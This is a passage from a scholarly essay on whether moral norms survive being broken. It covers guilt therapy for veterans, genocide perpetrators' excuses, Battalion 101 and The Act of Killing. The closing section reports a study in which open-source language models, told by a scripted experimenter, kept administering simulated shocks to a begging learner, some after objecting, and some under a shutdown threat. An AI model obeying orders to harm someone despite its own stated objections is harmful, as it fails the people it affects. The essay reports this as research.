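*Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that changes in patients' beliefs about their guilt statistically explained some of the therapy's effect on PTSD and depression three and six months later, but changes in how much they avoided painful thoughts and reminders did not. This fits the theory behind the therapy. However, the researchers could not randomise which patients changed their beliefs, so some may have blamed themselves less because they were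 already recovering.

### Accepting the guilt and making amends

Adaptive disclosure allows that a patient's guilt may be accurate. Gray, Nash and Litz, three of the therapy's developers, argue in *When Self-Blame Is Rational and Appropriate* (2017) that soldiers sometimes intentionally violate their own standards and are then right to blame themselves. They criticise the use of cognitive processing therapy, a standard PTSD treatment in which therapists use Socratic questions to test patients' beliefs. They fear that such questioning could help a soldier explain away an atrocity, and do the same with another if he returns to war.

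Gray and colleagues contrast "moral reassurance", such as telling oneself "I did the best I could", with "moral repair", which begins with accepting what one did. One of their working assumptions is that anguish, guilt and shame are "signs of an intact conscience". They thus infer from suffering that the norm survives, and they base treatment on this inference without testing it.

Supporters of cognitive processing therapy replied in *Correcting Misperceptions About Cognitive Processing Therapy to Treat Moral Injury* (2017) that they also accept that guilt can be accurate. They pointed out that no study had shown their treatment to be inadequate for moral injury. The two sides disagree more about what a therapist should do when guilt is accurate than about whether it can be.

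In a session of adaptive disclosure, a patient who did something wrong imagines confessing to a compassionate person whose moral judgement he respects, perhaps a relative. He describes what he did and what he thinks it means about him. Later he answers as that person. Litz and colleagues report that the imagined person usually expresses alarm and disappointment, but also tells the patient to make amends and do good. A patient with survivor guilt instead imagines talking to his dead friend, and then gives the friend's reply. Homework can include a real or symbolic apology, or a donation to a charity for people like those he harmed.

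An enhanced version of the treatment adds letters that the patient reads aloud, meditation on compassion, and a detailed plan for repair. In the 2024 trial, Litz and colleagues studied 174 veterans with PTSD related to a moral injury or a traumatic loss. They randomly assigned the veterans to 12 sessions of this version or of present-centred therapy, in which patients solve current problems and do not discuss the trauma. For the main measure of functioning, the veterans reported how much their symptoms disrupted work, social life and family life, with higher scores meaning more disruption.

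| Average score | Enhanced adaptive disclosure | Present-centred therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption before treatment | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Disruption after treatment | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Disruption six months later | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| PTSD severity before treatment | 36.1 | 35.7 |
| PTSD severity after treatment | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| PTSD severity six months later | 21.2 | 27.4 |

Litz and colleagues conclude that adaptive disclosure had a small to medium advantage at the end of treatment that did not last. The Military Health System's *PTSD Adaptive Disclosure* (2026) also reports no difference at follow-up. That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The main analysis found no difference in how much the two groups changed after treatment ended, and if they changed equally, the earlier gap remained. In the raw scores, the gap in disruption was smaller at three months but about as large at six months as at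 the end of treatment. However, only 75 of the 174 veterans supplied a six-month disruption score, so the long-term result is uncertain.

The same therapists delivered both treatments and may have preferred the new one. *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* (Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier trial with marines and sailors that was a harder test. Eight sessions of adaptive disclosure did no worse than 12 shorter sessions of cognitive processing therapy for PTSD, depression and daily functioning. The dispute about accurate guilt suggests that adaptive disclosure should do better among people who had really done wrong, but an overall average cannot show whether it did.

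The newest trial tested a related treatment called Impact of Killing, in which therapists work on beliefs about killing, self-forgiveness and moral repair. Maguen, Gloria and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, randomly assigned 100 veterans with PTSD to this treatment or to present-centred therapy. The Impact of Killing group improved more on PTSD and moral injury. It also improved more on one of the two main measures of functioning, with a medium-sized difference (d = 0.51), but not on the other. Angelo (2026) reports in *Treating Moral Injury* that the participants included veterans who had killed and others who felt responsible for a death, such as medics who could not save someone. The average result therefore covers both people who may have broken a norm and people who probably had not.

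### What relief from guilt would show

Suppose the sergeant accepts that he could not have known about the bomb, and his guilt lifts. His norm against needlessly endangering his crew may be as strong as before. He was wrong only about whether he had broken it. His recovery would also be evidence that he had been feeling guilt in the narrow sense, because agent-regret should survive the correction. The lorry driver, for example, still feels agent-regret even though he already knows that he was not at fault.

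An early pilot study of guilt reduction therapy, with 13 veterans and no comparison group, offers slight evidence of such a residue. Norman reports that the average score for guilty beliefs fell from 2.1 to 1.3, while distress about guilt fell only from 3.0 to 2.4. The remaining distress might be agent-regret, but it might equally be guilt the patients had good reason to feel, or guilt that takes longer than six sessions to fade.

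The sergeant's guilt could also lift without his correcting a mistake. He might accept a convenient excuse, which would be rationalisation. Or his norm might change, so that he thinks only intended harm is wrong, when he previously held himself responsible for carelessness too. The therapist could check for this change by asking him about another sergeant who ignored a clear warning of a bomb. If he still condemns that sergeant, he has probably kept his norm about carelessness.

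Relief that comes from making amends is harder to interpret. If a man feels less guilty after he apologises or makes amends, that is what we would expect if his guilt were the after-effect of a norm. But agent-regret can also lead people to make amends. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on restorative justice, which brings together people who caused harm and people who suffered it, to find ways to respond to accidental harm without blaming anyone. The lorry driver might feel better after doing something for the child's parents, even though he had broken no norm.

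Repair is also only one part of these treatments. In Angelo's article, Maguen says shame and stigma had kept many of the veterans her team spoke with from ever talking about killing. Telling someone who does not recoil may itself bring relief. On Litz and Walker's theory, patients recover largely by regaining a sense of belonging, which could help them whether or not they still think they did wrong.

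Gray and colleagues cite an early trial of adaptive disclosure, which had no comparison group, as showing that patients can come to see themselves less negatively while still blaming themselves. If so, these patients still judged that they had done wrong but suffered less.

None of these trials was designed to test whether a norm had survived. The guilt reduction trial enrolled veterans who felt guilty, whether or not their guilt was accurate. The 2024 trial of adaptive disclosure included people haunted by their own acts, by other people's cruelty or by a friend's death, and it did not measure moral injury as an outcome. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) note in *Moral injury prevention and intervention* that few studies in this field report whether patients had done something wrong, failed to act or suffered a betrayal.

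A trial that did test it would have independent assessors judge before treatment, from interviews and military records, whether each patient's guilt rested on a factual mistake. They could then randomly assign patients of both kinds to each therapy. If guilt depends on believing that one broke a norm, correcting mistakes should mainly help the patients who had made one. Patients who already knew they were blameless should benefit little from correction, and their response to repair would show how far making amends relieves agent-regret. The assessors would also need to ask all patients, before and after treatment, how they would judge a stranger who had knowingly done what they blame themselves for.

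## Perpetrators of mass killing: remorse, excuses and pride

Veterans who enter treatment for guilt already suspect that they did wrong, whereas people who took part in mass killing are more likely to give their accounts in a court or a prison. In *Of Monsters and Men* (2015), Mohamed found that most defendants who talk about such crimes try to justify or excuse them. Some express remorse, and a few are proud. According to an old argument in criminology, even an excuse shows that the speaker still holds the norm he broke, because an act that seemed right to him would need no excuse.

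The best material comes from Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of up to a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Ordinary civilians did much of the killing, often with machetes, and they often knew their victims. A United Nations tribunal later tried 75 people, many of them former leaders, and local courts in Rwanda judged far more.

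### What an excuse presupposes

The argument comes from Gresham Sykes and David Matza's *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), which disputed other sociologists' view that juvenile delinquents belonged to a subculture that had reversed respectable values. Sykes and Matza reasoned that a boy who thought stealing was right would be indignant when the police caught him, as a persecuted religious believer is. Many delinquents seem guilty or ashamed instead, and they also tend to admire honest people and avoid stealing from friends.

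Sykes and Matza concluded that delinquents accept the ordinary norms but stretch the exceptions. Most people think that a soldier may kill an enemy in battle but not a captive, and the law accepts defences such as compulsion. A delinquent adds further exceptions that other people would reject. Sykes and Matza called these "techniques of neutralization" and listed five:

- Denial of responsibility: forces beyond my control made me do it.
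- Denial of injury: nobody was really hurt.
- Denial of the victim: he deserved it.
- Condemnation of the condemners: my accusers are hypocrites or have a grudge.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: I owed it to my friends, or to a cause.

Killers concede more with some of these excuses than with others. A killer who says he had no choice implies that the killing would have been wrong if he had been free to refuse. If he says the victims were dangerous, he implies only that killing harmless people is wrong. If he attacks the judges, he concedes nothing about killing.

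The theory is difficult to use as evidence that norms persist. Sykes and Matza wrote that a delinquent can stay committed to a norm while treating his own violations as acceptable. Suppose a man believes that killing is wrong, but on the morning of a massacre he sincerely accepts that it is permitted against one group. His general norm survives, but it no longer covers the people he kills, so he is not acting against it. If he thinks of the exception only afterwards, he did act against it. To test whether he really believes in the exception, one could ask whether he would accept the same excuse from someone who had killed the man's family.

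The other difficulty is that an excuse may address a norm held by the listener and not by the speaker. Sykes and Matza mention the sociologist Max Weber's point that a thief can recognise the law as legitimate without accepting that it is morally right. They thought that delinquents usually accept that it is both. A defendant on trial for genocide may be more like Weber's thief, and know only that the court condemns what he did.

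### Appeals to good character at the tribunal

Bryant, Schimke and colleagues (2017) read more than 10,000 pages of testimony by 27 defendants at the tribunal for Rwanda for *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators*. All the defendants were men, and many had been ministers, army officers or mayors. Nineteen were sentenced and eight were acquitted. The researchers counted each use of a neutralization technique and divided the total by the number of days of testimony.

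Defendants used the five classic techniques, and two that later criminologists added, a total of 5.61 times a day. They condemned their accusers 3.12 times a day and denied responsibility 1.81 times, but rarely used the others. They appealed to their own good character 6.84 times a day, more than all seven techniques combined. A defendant would testify that he had hidden Tutsi, had nothing against them or had called for peace, and so could not have committed such crimes. Defendants also presented themselves or other Hutu as victims 1.48 times a day.

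Three men, who used the two new techniques far more often than anyone else, account for much of the total for good character. Five defendants never used either technique.

Most of the classic excuses require the speaker to admit what he did, which is probably why these defendants seldom used them. An appeal to good character usually denies the act rather than excusing it, because the speaker claims he is too decent to have joined a massacre. That claim may have been true of some of the eight who were acquitted.

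The problem of Weber's thief is also serious here, because everyone in the courtroom knew what the judges thought of genocide. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of defendants who hold a norm against mass killing present themselves as good men, and that 80% of those who don't hold it do the same because they want to be released. If the two kinds of defendant are equally common, hearing a man present himself this way raises the probability that he holds the norm only from 50% to 53%.

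The defendants' omissions also suggest that they were adapting to their audience. None of them denied that Tutsi were human, although the propaganda of 1994 had called Tutsi cockroaches. Bryant and colleagues point out that such dehumanizing language would have damaged a defendant's case, even if it might have raised his standing among some Hutu exiles. On average, the defendants called the events a "war" 8.56 times a day and a "genocide" 0.65 times.

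Bryant and colleagues caution that defendants may or may not have believed their own accounts, and that the transcripts can't show when an excuse first arose. One of the researchers, Hollie Nyseth Brehm, has also talked to people in Rwanda outside the tribunal. According to the Mershon Center's *Perpetrators of genocide say they're 'good people'* (2017), she said that many of them "have to convince themselves that they are good people". This is more direct support for Sykes and Matza's argument, because people who make excuses to themselves aren't trying to persuade a judge. But it is one researcher's impression, and she did not report how many people she meant.

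### Guilt before and after a community court

Rwanda's own courts dealt with far more people. In 2006 the government was bringing prisoners back to the communities where they had allegedly committed their crimes. There they faced elected local judges in courts called gacaca, and survivors and neighbours gave evidence in front of them.

Kanyangara, Rimé and colleagues (2014), in *Trust, Individual Guilt, Collective Guilt and Dispositions Toward Reconciliation*, surveyed 184 accused prisoners and 200 survivors before and after they took part in the hearings. The control groups were nearly the same size and came from neighbourhoods where no trial was due for another year. The researchers measured personal guilt by asking people to rate statements such as "I am responsible for what happened" and "I blame myself for what happened" from 0 to 5. After the hearings, the prisoners' guilt rose and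 the survivors' guilt fell, while guilt in both control groups stayed about the same.

These statements don't distinguish guilt over breaking a norm from survivor guilt. Averaged over the two surveys, prisoners who went through the courts scored 1.89 and survivors 1.18. A prisoner might also agree that he was responsible because he had just said so in court, whatever he felt about it.

The rise in guilt is more informative than its level. At the hearing, a prisoner had to listen to people describe what he and others had done to their families. If his norm was intact but he had never registered much of the harm, the testimony should have made him feel guiltier, much as restoring the signal would in the experiments on people following orders. But his guilt would also rise if the court taught him to condemn something that had not troubled him before. Kanyangara and colleagues' survey can't distinguish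 these two explanations because it began 12 years after the genocide.

The prisoners also had an incentive to express guilt, because those who confessed before the proceedings and asked for forgiveness received much shorter sentences. Survivors noticed this, and after the hearings they trusted the apologies less and were less willing to forgive. Even before any testimony, prisoners awaiting a hearing expressed more guilt about what their group had done than the control prisoners did. Anticipating the hearing may have made them reflect, or they may have been rehearsing what they would say. The researchers took their last measurements within a couple of weeks of the hearings, and they consider the lack of longer follow-up the study's main limitation.

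A person's statements are a better test of remorse when there is no longer a reward for expressing it. Biljana Plavšić, a former Bosnian Serb leader, expressed remorse to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and received a light sentence. Mohamed reports that she later said she had done nothing wrong.

Dražen Erdemović's remorse is easier to believe. He belonged to a firing squad that shot more than a thousand people after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995, and told the same tribunal that he would have been killed if he had refused. He also said that he could not sleep, drank, hated himself and sent his wife and child away. He had told journalists about the massacre before the tribunal charged him. He expressed remorse even as he offered an excuse, so the excuse can't have been a sign that he had stopped caring. He may well have had no choice, but he still seems to have judged that he had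 done something terrible.

### Killers who hid people

Bigabo and Jansen (2020), in *From Child to Genocide Perpetrator*, recorded the life stories of six men and two women in a Rwandan prison. Most of the eight said they had known they were doing wrong. If so, they overrode a norm they held at the time. But the researchers chose the eight partly because they openly accepted responsibility, and all of them had attended a therapy programme that both researchers worked for. Bigabo and Jansen didn't check the stories against court records or other sources.

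The prisoners also did not fully accept responsibility. Most described their part as unplanned and blamed the group or the pressure on them. One man, Félicien, said he was a *génocidaire* (a perpetrator of genocide) in the sense that the killing happened and he was there, but that God knew it had been "a kind of accident". He said this in a private room to people he trusted, more than twenty years after the killings. He had less to gain from an excuse there than at a trial, though he may have wanted his visitors to think well of him.

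Five of the eight said they had hidden Tutsi in their houses while taking part in killings elsewhere. Jean Marie said he took a leading role in the search parties so that nobody would search his own house, where his mother and cousins were staying. Another man described a secret agreement among men in his village who had Tutsi wives. If anyone killed one of the wives, the others would take revenge by killing the rest.

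These men hid people while the killing was going on, which could be much better evidence than regret expressed later. It shows that they did not want every Tutsi dead. But most of the people they protected seem to have been relatives, and a man can protect his wife out of love or loyalty without thinking it wrong to kill other Tutsi. The evidence for a general norm would be stronger if the men had taken risks for strangers. Jean Marie's explanation is also suspiciously flattering, because it presents his leadership of a killing group as a rescue.

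Other killers spoke to the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld. Blackie, Hitchcott and Joseph, in *Looking for Post-Traumatic Growth in Perpetrators of the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, quote one who told him, "I thought wrong, I went wrong, I did wrong." The same man said that some of his fellow killers preferred to recall the good times, with their comfort and abundance. As far as one can trust Hatzfeld's translation and editing, this man clearly judged his actions wrong when he spoke. But "I thought wrong" suggests that he may have believed he was right when he killed. Another of Hatzfeld's interviewees said that everybody had to turn up with a blade and do a decent stretch of work, as if killing were a communal duty. If these men saw it that way, their remorse came from a norm they had regained or acquired later.

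### Excuses before, during and after the act

Sykes and Matza thought that people often prepare an excuse before they act, which makes the act easier. Few sources can be used to check this, because most perpetrators explain their actions years later. An exception is the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of some 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. Browning worked mainly from interrogations by German prosecutors in the 1960s. These are late too, but many men described the same events, so he could compare their accounts.

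On 13 July 1942, the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered his men outside the Polish village of Józefów and told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people there. Visibly upset, he said the order came from the highest authorities and the men should remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Some also recalled him blaming the Jews for the American boycott of German goods. Trapp was already denying responsibility and presenting the victims as enemies before the shooting began.

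Trapp's speech suggests that he expected his men to hold a norm against shooting women and children, and to need a reason for setting it aside. It is weaker evidence that the men did hold this norm, since officers also give rousing reasons for attacks that no soldier thinks wrong.

One policeman at the Józefów massacre said that he shot only children, after the man next to him had shot their mothers. He said he had reasoned at the time that a child could not survive without its mother, and that this was supposed to be "soothing to my conscience". He was speaking about twenty years later, so he may have remembered it wrongly. But he is unlikely to have invented the story for a prosecutor, since it would hardly have helped him. If he did reason this way during the massacre, he felt a need to soothe his conscience while he was shooting, and his excuse is among the best evidence in the literature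 that a norm persisted while it was being overridden.

An excuse made long after an act is better evidence of what the person needs now than of the act itself. Paul Bisengimana, a Rwandan mayor who pleaded guilty to crimes against humanity, expressed remorse for "not having been able" to save lives. Mohamed points out that this wording attributes his failure to a lack of power rather than a choice. He may have believed that in 1994 or come to believe it in prison.

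The battalion also shows how much an excuse can depend on who hears it. Browning found that most of the men who avoided shooting told their comrades they were too weak for it, and hardly any said they were too good. Refusing to shoot violated the unit's norm of toughness, and a man who objected on moral grounds would have been accusing everyone else. The men's excuses were a response to that norm, whatever they privately thought of it. A Rwandan defendant who assures his judges that he loves peace may likewise be responding to their norm against killing.

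### Revulsion and habit in Battalion 101

After his speech, Trapp made the unusual offer that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen did. The rest rounded up the villagers, and those assigned to the firing squads shot at least 1,500 people, one by one and at close range. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the shooters later asked to stop, hid or deliberately missed. That evening the men were shaken and bitter, and they ate little and drank heavily.

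In the following months most of the men got used to killing. Auxiliaries from Eastern Europe did much of the shooting at the next massacre, and the battalion then forced tens of thousands of people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Later its men hunted down Jews hiding in the forests. By the end the battalion had shot at least 38,000 people and deported another 45,000. Few of them expressed remorse to their interrogators.

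The men who had stopped shooting at Józefów mostly gave physical revulsion rather than a principle as their reason. Browning still thought the revulsion might have come from humane instincts, since ordinary policemen could not be expected to explain their feelings in abstract terms. On his reading, few of them arrived eager to kill. They went along because they deferred to authority, and because refusing would have left the unpleasant work to their comrades and looked like cowardice.

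The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but he argued that the policemen thought the killing was right, because German culture had long taught that Jews were a mortal danger who had to be eliminated. In his view, their distress at Józefów was a reaction to the blood and shattered skulls, like a medical student's at a first operation. If so, they did not override any norm. Goldhagen pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered and to photographs in which the men look proud. He also noted that they could have refused without serious punishment, which Browning accepts.

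Much of their disagreement is about which testimony to believe. Goldhagen rejected a man's claims of reluctance unless other evidence supported them, because suspects had good reason to lie. This caution is sensible, but a historian who discards most reports of reluctance will conclude that the men killed willingly, whether or not they did. The men also had a legal reason to hide hatred of Jews, since German law treated killing from racial hatred as murder. The interrogations may therefore understate both their reluctance and their hatred.

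Browning found that the men were much less disturbed by putting people on trains to Treblinka than by shooting them, although far more people died through these deportations than at Józefów. This supports Goldhagen's view that gore was what upset most of them. It would also fit an intact norm against killing that was triggered less strongly because the victims died out of sight.

The dozen men who stepped out had not yet seen any blood, and neither had Trapp when he gave his speech, so the sight of it can't explain how they behaved before the shooting. Heinz Buchmann, a reserve lieutenant who ran a family business in Hamburg, heard about the plan the night before, said he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and received another assignment. These men make Goldhagen's account hard to accept for the whole battalion. But there were few of them, and Buchmann and the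 men who stepped out acted on their objection, so they don't show that the men who stayed shared it.

One of the policemen who took part in the shooting said later that nobody had thought about it at the time, and that it first occurred to him years afterwards that it had not been right. His remark is stronger evidence than John Smail's against premise 4, that the person accepted the norm when he acted, because he did not recall having any objection at the time.

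### How breaking a norm can weaken it

Habit may dull people's feelings about breaking a norm, and the psychologist Judson Mills found evidence in 1958 that breaking one can also change their judgement of it. He asked sixth-graders how wrong they thought cheating was. He then gave them a prize contest that was very hard to win honestly, and made cheating look undetectable, though he could detect it. When he asked them again the next day, those who had cheated had become more lenient, and those who had resisted had become stricter.

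The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A child who thinks cheating is wrong and knows he has just cheated can't undo the act, but he can decide that cheating is not so bad. On this explanation, only a child who held the norm when he cheated would feel the discomfort, so his softer view afterward is evidence that he overrode a norm and that the norm then began to weaken.

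The experiment has limits, and nobody could run the same one with killing. Mills could not randomly choose which children would cheat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some cheaters may have been making excuses to him rather than changing their minds. A child who becomes somewhat more lenient about cheating in a contest also still disapproves of it.

Trapp's conduct looks like a much darker version of the same process. According to Browning, he wept at Józefów. In September 1942 he received an order to have 200 people shot in reprisal for the death of a German sergeant. He wept again when his men shot 78 Poles, and tried to avoid killing more of them. He then more than filled the quota by having about 180 Jews shot, apparently without the same hesitation. He seems to have kept his norm against killing helpless people when the victims were Poles, but gradually lost it when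 they were Jews. A neutralisation would look the same if someone came to believe it, because they would still hold the general rule but no longer apply it to a whole group of people.

*Growing up in armed groups*, a study of child soldiers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, summarises earlier interviews in which former child soldiers described violence as frightening at first, then normal and acceptable, and finally exciting. Psychologists call this excitement appetitive aggression. A person who has it finds hurting others thrilling, even when it brings no other benefit.

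Some researchers think that enjoying violence protects fighters from trauma. One paper on armed groups in eastern Congo is titled *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*. *Combat high or traumatic stress* (Köbach, Schaal and Elbert, 2015) reports on interviews with 213 former fighters from the same region. Those who had committed more violence enjoyed it more but did not have more symptoms of trauma. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* (2015), the group's repeat of the study in Burundi, found that the number of violent acts a man had committed best predicted his enjoyment of violence, while the number of traumatic events he had been through best predicted his trauma symptoms.

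This seems to contradict the studies of American veterans, in which killing was associated with slightly more post-traumatic stress. The difference may partly depend on whether the fighters had chosen to join. *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* describes a study of 204 fighters in eastern Congo in which committing violence was associated with PTSD among forced recruits but not among volunteers. This would make sense if the forced recruits were acting against a norm and the volunteers mostly were not. But armed groups also threaten and beat the children they abduct, and a boy who kills to avoid being killed may simply be more frightened than a volunteer.

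These studies leave it unclear whether committing violence leads people to enjoy it, or whether people who enjoy violence commit more of it. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* found that the number of crimes a person had committed predicted enjoyment of violence, both among formerly abducted children in northern Uganda and among Ugandans who had never been abducted. The researchers concluded that violence breeds violence, but their data fit equally well with the enjoyment coming first.

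Enjoying a killing is also different from approving of it, since someone can be thrilled by it and ashamed of the thrill. Having few symptoms of PTSD doesn't mean that a person feels little guilt, either. The strongest evidence in the child soldiers' accounts that their norms eroded is the word "acceptable", because it describes a change in what they judged to be permissible.

### Anwar Congo

Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* is about perpetrators who never lost power, unlike those in Rwanda and Germany, who described their crimes after losing it. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed an estimated half a million people whom they accused of being communists. Nobody has stood trial, and in North Sumatra the former death-squad leaders are celebrities. Oppenheimer invited several of them to re-enact their killings in whatever style they liked.

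Anwar Congo, who is said to have killed a thousand people himself, takes Oppenheimer to a rooftop and demonstrates on a friend how he strangled his victims with wire. He explains that beating them had spilled too much blood. Then he dances a cha-cha. He says he killed happily. He also says he has used music, alcohol and drugs to forget, and that he has nightmares about a man he beheaded, whose eyes he never closed.

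During the filming Congo plays a victim of torture and can't finish the scene. Later he watches the footage and says he could feel what the people he tortured felt. Oppenheimer tells him it was far worse for them, because they knew they were going to die. At the end Congo returns to the rooftop and retches repeatedly.

Rwandan prisoners could shorten their sentences by confessing, which gave them a reason to feign remorse. Anwar Congo's society gave him no such reason, because his neighbours and the government treated him as a hero and remorse could only damage that reputation. But he loved films and was on camera, and Mohamed reports that critics have wondered whether the retching was his idea of how a film should end.

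Even if Congo's distress was real, it may not have been guilt. Mohamed argues that Congo was traumatised by his own crimes, and that trauma does not require either innocence or remorse. Congo never takes full responsibility, and the dead man's open eyes could haunt someone who was only horrified by the corpse. The scene that comes closest to guilt is a fantasy he stages himself, in which women dance at a waterfall and the ghost of a man he murdered gives him a medal and thanks him for sending him to heaven. The scene suggests that Congo had doubts about the killings, because otherwise he would probably not need his victim's thanks.

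Adi Zulkadry, another of the executioners, says more directly in the film that killing is the worst crime a person can commit, and that the trick is to find the right excuse so as not to feel guilty. He also says that the winners define what counts as a war crime, and that he is a winner. Zulkadry thus openly describes neutralising his own guilt. He appears untroubled, but by his own account he needed an excuse to avoid feeling guilty, and he still judges killing to be the worst crime.

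### Persistence, erosion and competing duties

Norms against killing seem to have persisted most clearly in Erdemović and in the policeman who shot only children. Erdemović described his crime before anyone had charged him and later reported severe distress. The policeman remembered needing an excuse as he fired. Zulkadry is another case if his remark was sincere, although it shows only that he still judged killing wrong and gives no sign that he suffered. Congo's distress is less certain evidence, because horror and performance could explain much of it.

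The Rwandan evidence is weaker than its volume suggests. The testimony of the 27 defendants is almost no evidence of what they believed in 1994, since a man with no norm against killing Tutsi would have presented himself to the judges in much the same way. The prisoners in the community courts reported more guilt after hearing survivors speak, but they may have learned to feel it there. Hatzfeld's remorseful killer clearly condemned himself later, but we can't tell from his own words whether he would have done so during the killing.

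Erosion is the best explanation for the child soldiers, and for Trapp after Józefów. It probably also applies to many of his men, unless Goldhagen is right that they never had the norm. The train deportations can't settle this, because a man whose norm had eroded and a man who never had the norm would both feel little.

Several killers acted on a different norm. The Rwandan who described the secret agreement about Tutsi wives said he did not hate Tutsi but did not know how to refuse the government. Browning's policemen did not want to leave their comrades to do the shooting alone. Jean Marie, if we believe him, killed to protect his mother. The Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj told his judges that taking part in a war is not a crime, and defended his inflammatory speeches as what any leader would say in wartime.

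A competing duty can outweigh a norm against killing without weakening it, as in Bernard Williams's account of Agamemnon, or it can replace the norm. The difference should show in how the person feels about the victims once the duty has ended. Šešelj showed no regret and seems to have thought that he had simply done his duty. The policemen are harder to classify, since most of them were distressed after the first massacre but few expressed remorse in the 1960s. Loyalty to their comrades may have overridden their norm against killing at Józefów, and little of that norm may have remained by the time they were hunting people in the forests.

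## Language models put through Milgram's procedure

A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeatedly making these predictions. Developers then train it to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, so these two parts of its training conflict when it receives a harmful order.

Two teams have recently put language models in the position of Milgram's teacher. Researchers can run the same session with a model many times, changing one detail each time, and can even delete what the model wrote earlier in the session. They can't rerun the events at Józefów to see what the men of Battalion 101 would have done without Trapp's speech.

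### Twelve buttons and eleven models

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 models that anyone can download. Each model played Alice, a teacher's assistant, while the experimenter and the learner, Bob, followed a script. The experimenter read out two words and Bob repeated them. If he got them in the wrong order, the experimenter told Alice to press the next of 12 numbered buttons.

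Bob called the first shocks barely perceptible. By buttons 7 and 8 he said they were very painful, and at 9 and 10 he begged to stop. After button 11 he stopped responding, and the script counted his silence as a wrong answer. The model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", and could then add a comment. When it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a session, and the next refusal ended it.

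Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied whether the model could see its own earlier comments, whether the last demand to continue was a threat to shut it down, and whether the program entered every second press as if the model had chosen it. They ran each model 30 times in each of the eight resulting conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs.

In the paper's table of results, models gave the final shock in 800 of the 2,640 runs (30%), and three models (Gemma 3n, LFM2 and gpt-oss-20B) account for 615 of those. These results are milder than the abstract suggests when it says that most models reached or approached the final shock. In the condition most like Milgram's, where the model could see its comments and there were no threats or forced presses, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs (20%), compared with 65% of the men in Milgram's baseline experiment.

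Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in 240 runs. When the program was entering half of the presses, though, the model sometimes pressed button 10 after Bob had begged to stop. Adding the threat of shutdown to the Milgram-like condition made little difference overall, reducing the number of final shocks only from 65 to 61.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy report seeing in the transcripts that models complied while expressing distress, as Milgram's participants did. They have not counted these cases, so we don't know how common this was or whether the models that expressed more distress stopped sooner.

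Refusals are better evidence of a pull to stop, because the researchers counted them and a refusal interrupts the act. When LFM2 refused in the Milgram-like condition, its first refusal came at about button 9 on average, after Bob had said that the shocks were very painful. But it still gave the final shock in 28 of 30 runs, and the experimenter needed to insist only about twice. This behavior looks much like Fred Prozi's, who kept pressing despite his repeated objections, although it doesn't show that LFM2 felt anything.

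The results for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are harder to interpret. In the Milgram-like condition, nearly 40% of their replies did not follow the required format. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, but they have not checked. The program discarded such replies and asked again, up to ten times, and the model had no record of having answered. If a model refused in the wrong format 60% of the time and complied 40% of the time, it would comply at least once in ten attempts about 99% of the time. A final shock reached this way is weak evidence of whether the model gave in to authority, because the program kept asking until it got a usable reply.

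### When the comments disappear

The most informative comparison is between runs without threats or forced presses that differ only in whether the model could see its earlier comments. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which each model gave the final shock.

| Model | Comments kept | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 |
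| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| LFM2 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.5 Air | 0 each | 0 each |

When DeepSeek-V3 could see its own comments, it resisted all five demands to continue in every run. Without them, it gave the final shock in most runs. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did not test whether the differences they found were statistically significant, but this one is unlikely to be due to chance. The 30 runs reused ten random sequences of words and answers. Even if they counted as only ten independent runs, a difference of 0 versus 6 runs ending in the final shock would arise by chance about once in 90 tries.

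Within a session, a model has no memory apart from the text it receives. If the program deletes one of the model's comments, the model continues as if it had never made the comment. Pihlakas and Dagohoy advise developers to keep such comments so that models can take their past hesitations into account. On this view, stated objections restrain the model. If it has written that Bob is suffering and that this is worrying, those words will be in its input when the next order comes, and a refusal follows naturally from them. Milgram thought that protesting could instead make it easier for people to go on.

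The timing of the refusals gives this explanation some support. DeepSeek-V3 first refused at button 7.9 on average when it could see its own earlier comments, and at 10.3 when it could not. Before its first refusal, it could only have seen comments it wrote while complying, so those must have had an effect, not just the reasons it gave once it had started to refuse.

However, Pihlakas and Dagohoy did not analyse what the comments said. Without comments, the model's side of the conversation is the word "PRESSED" repeated, and a program that predicts text may continue the repetition. Any comment would then break the pattern, whatever its content. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that this kind of tendency contributes to compliance.

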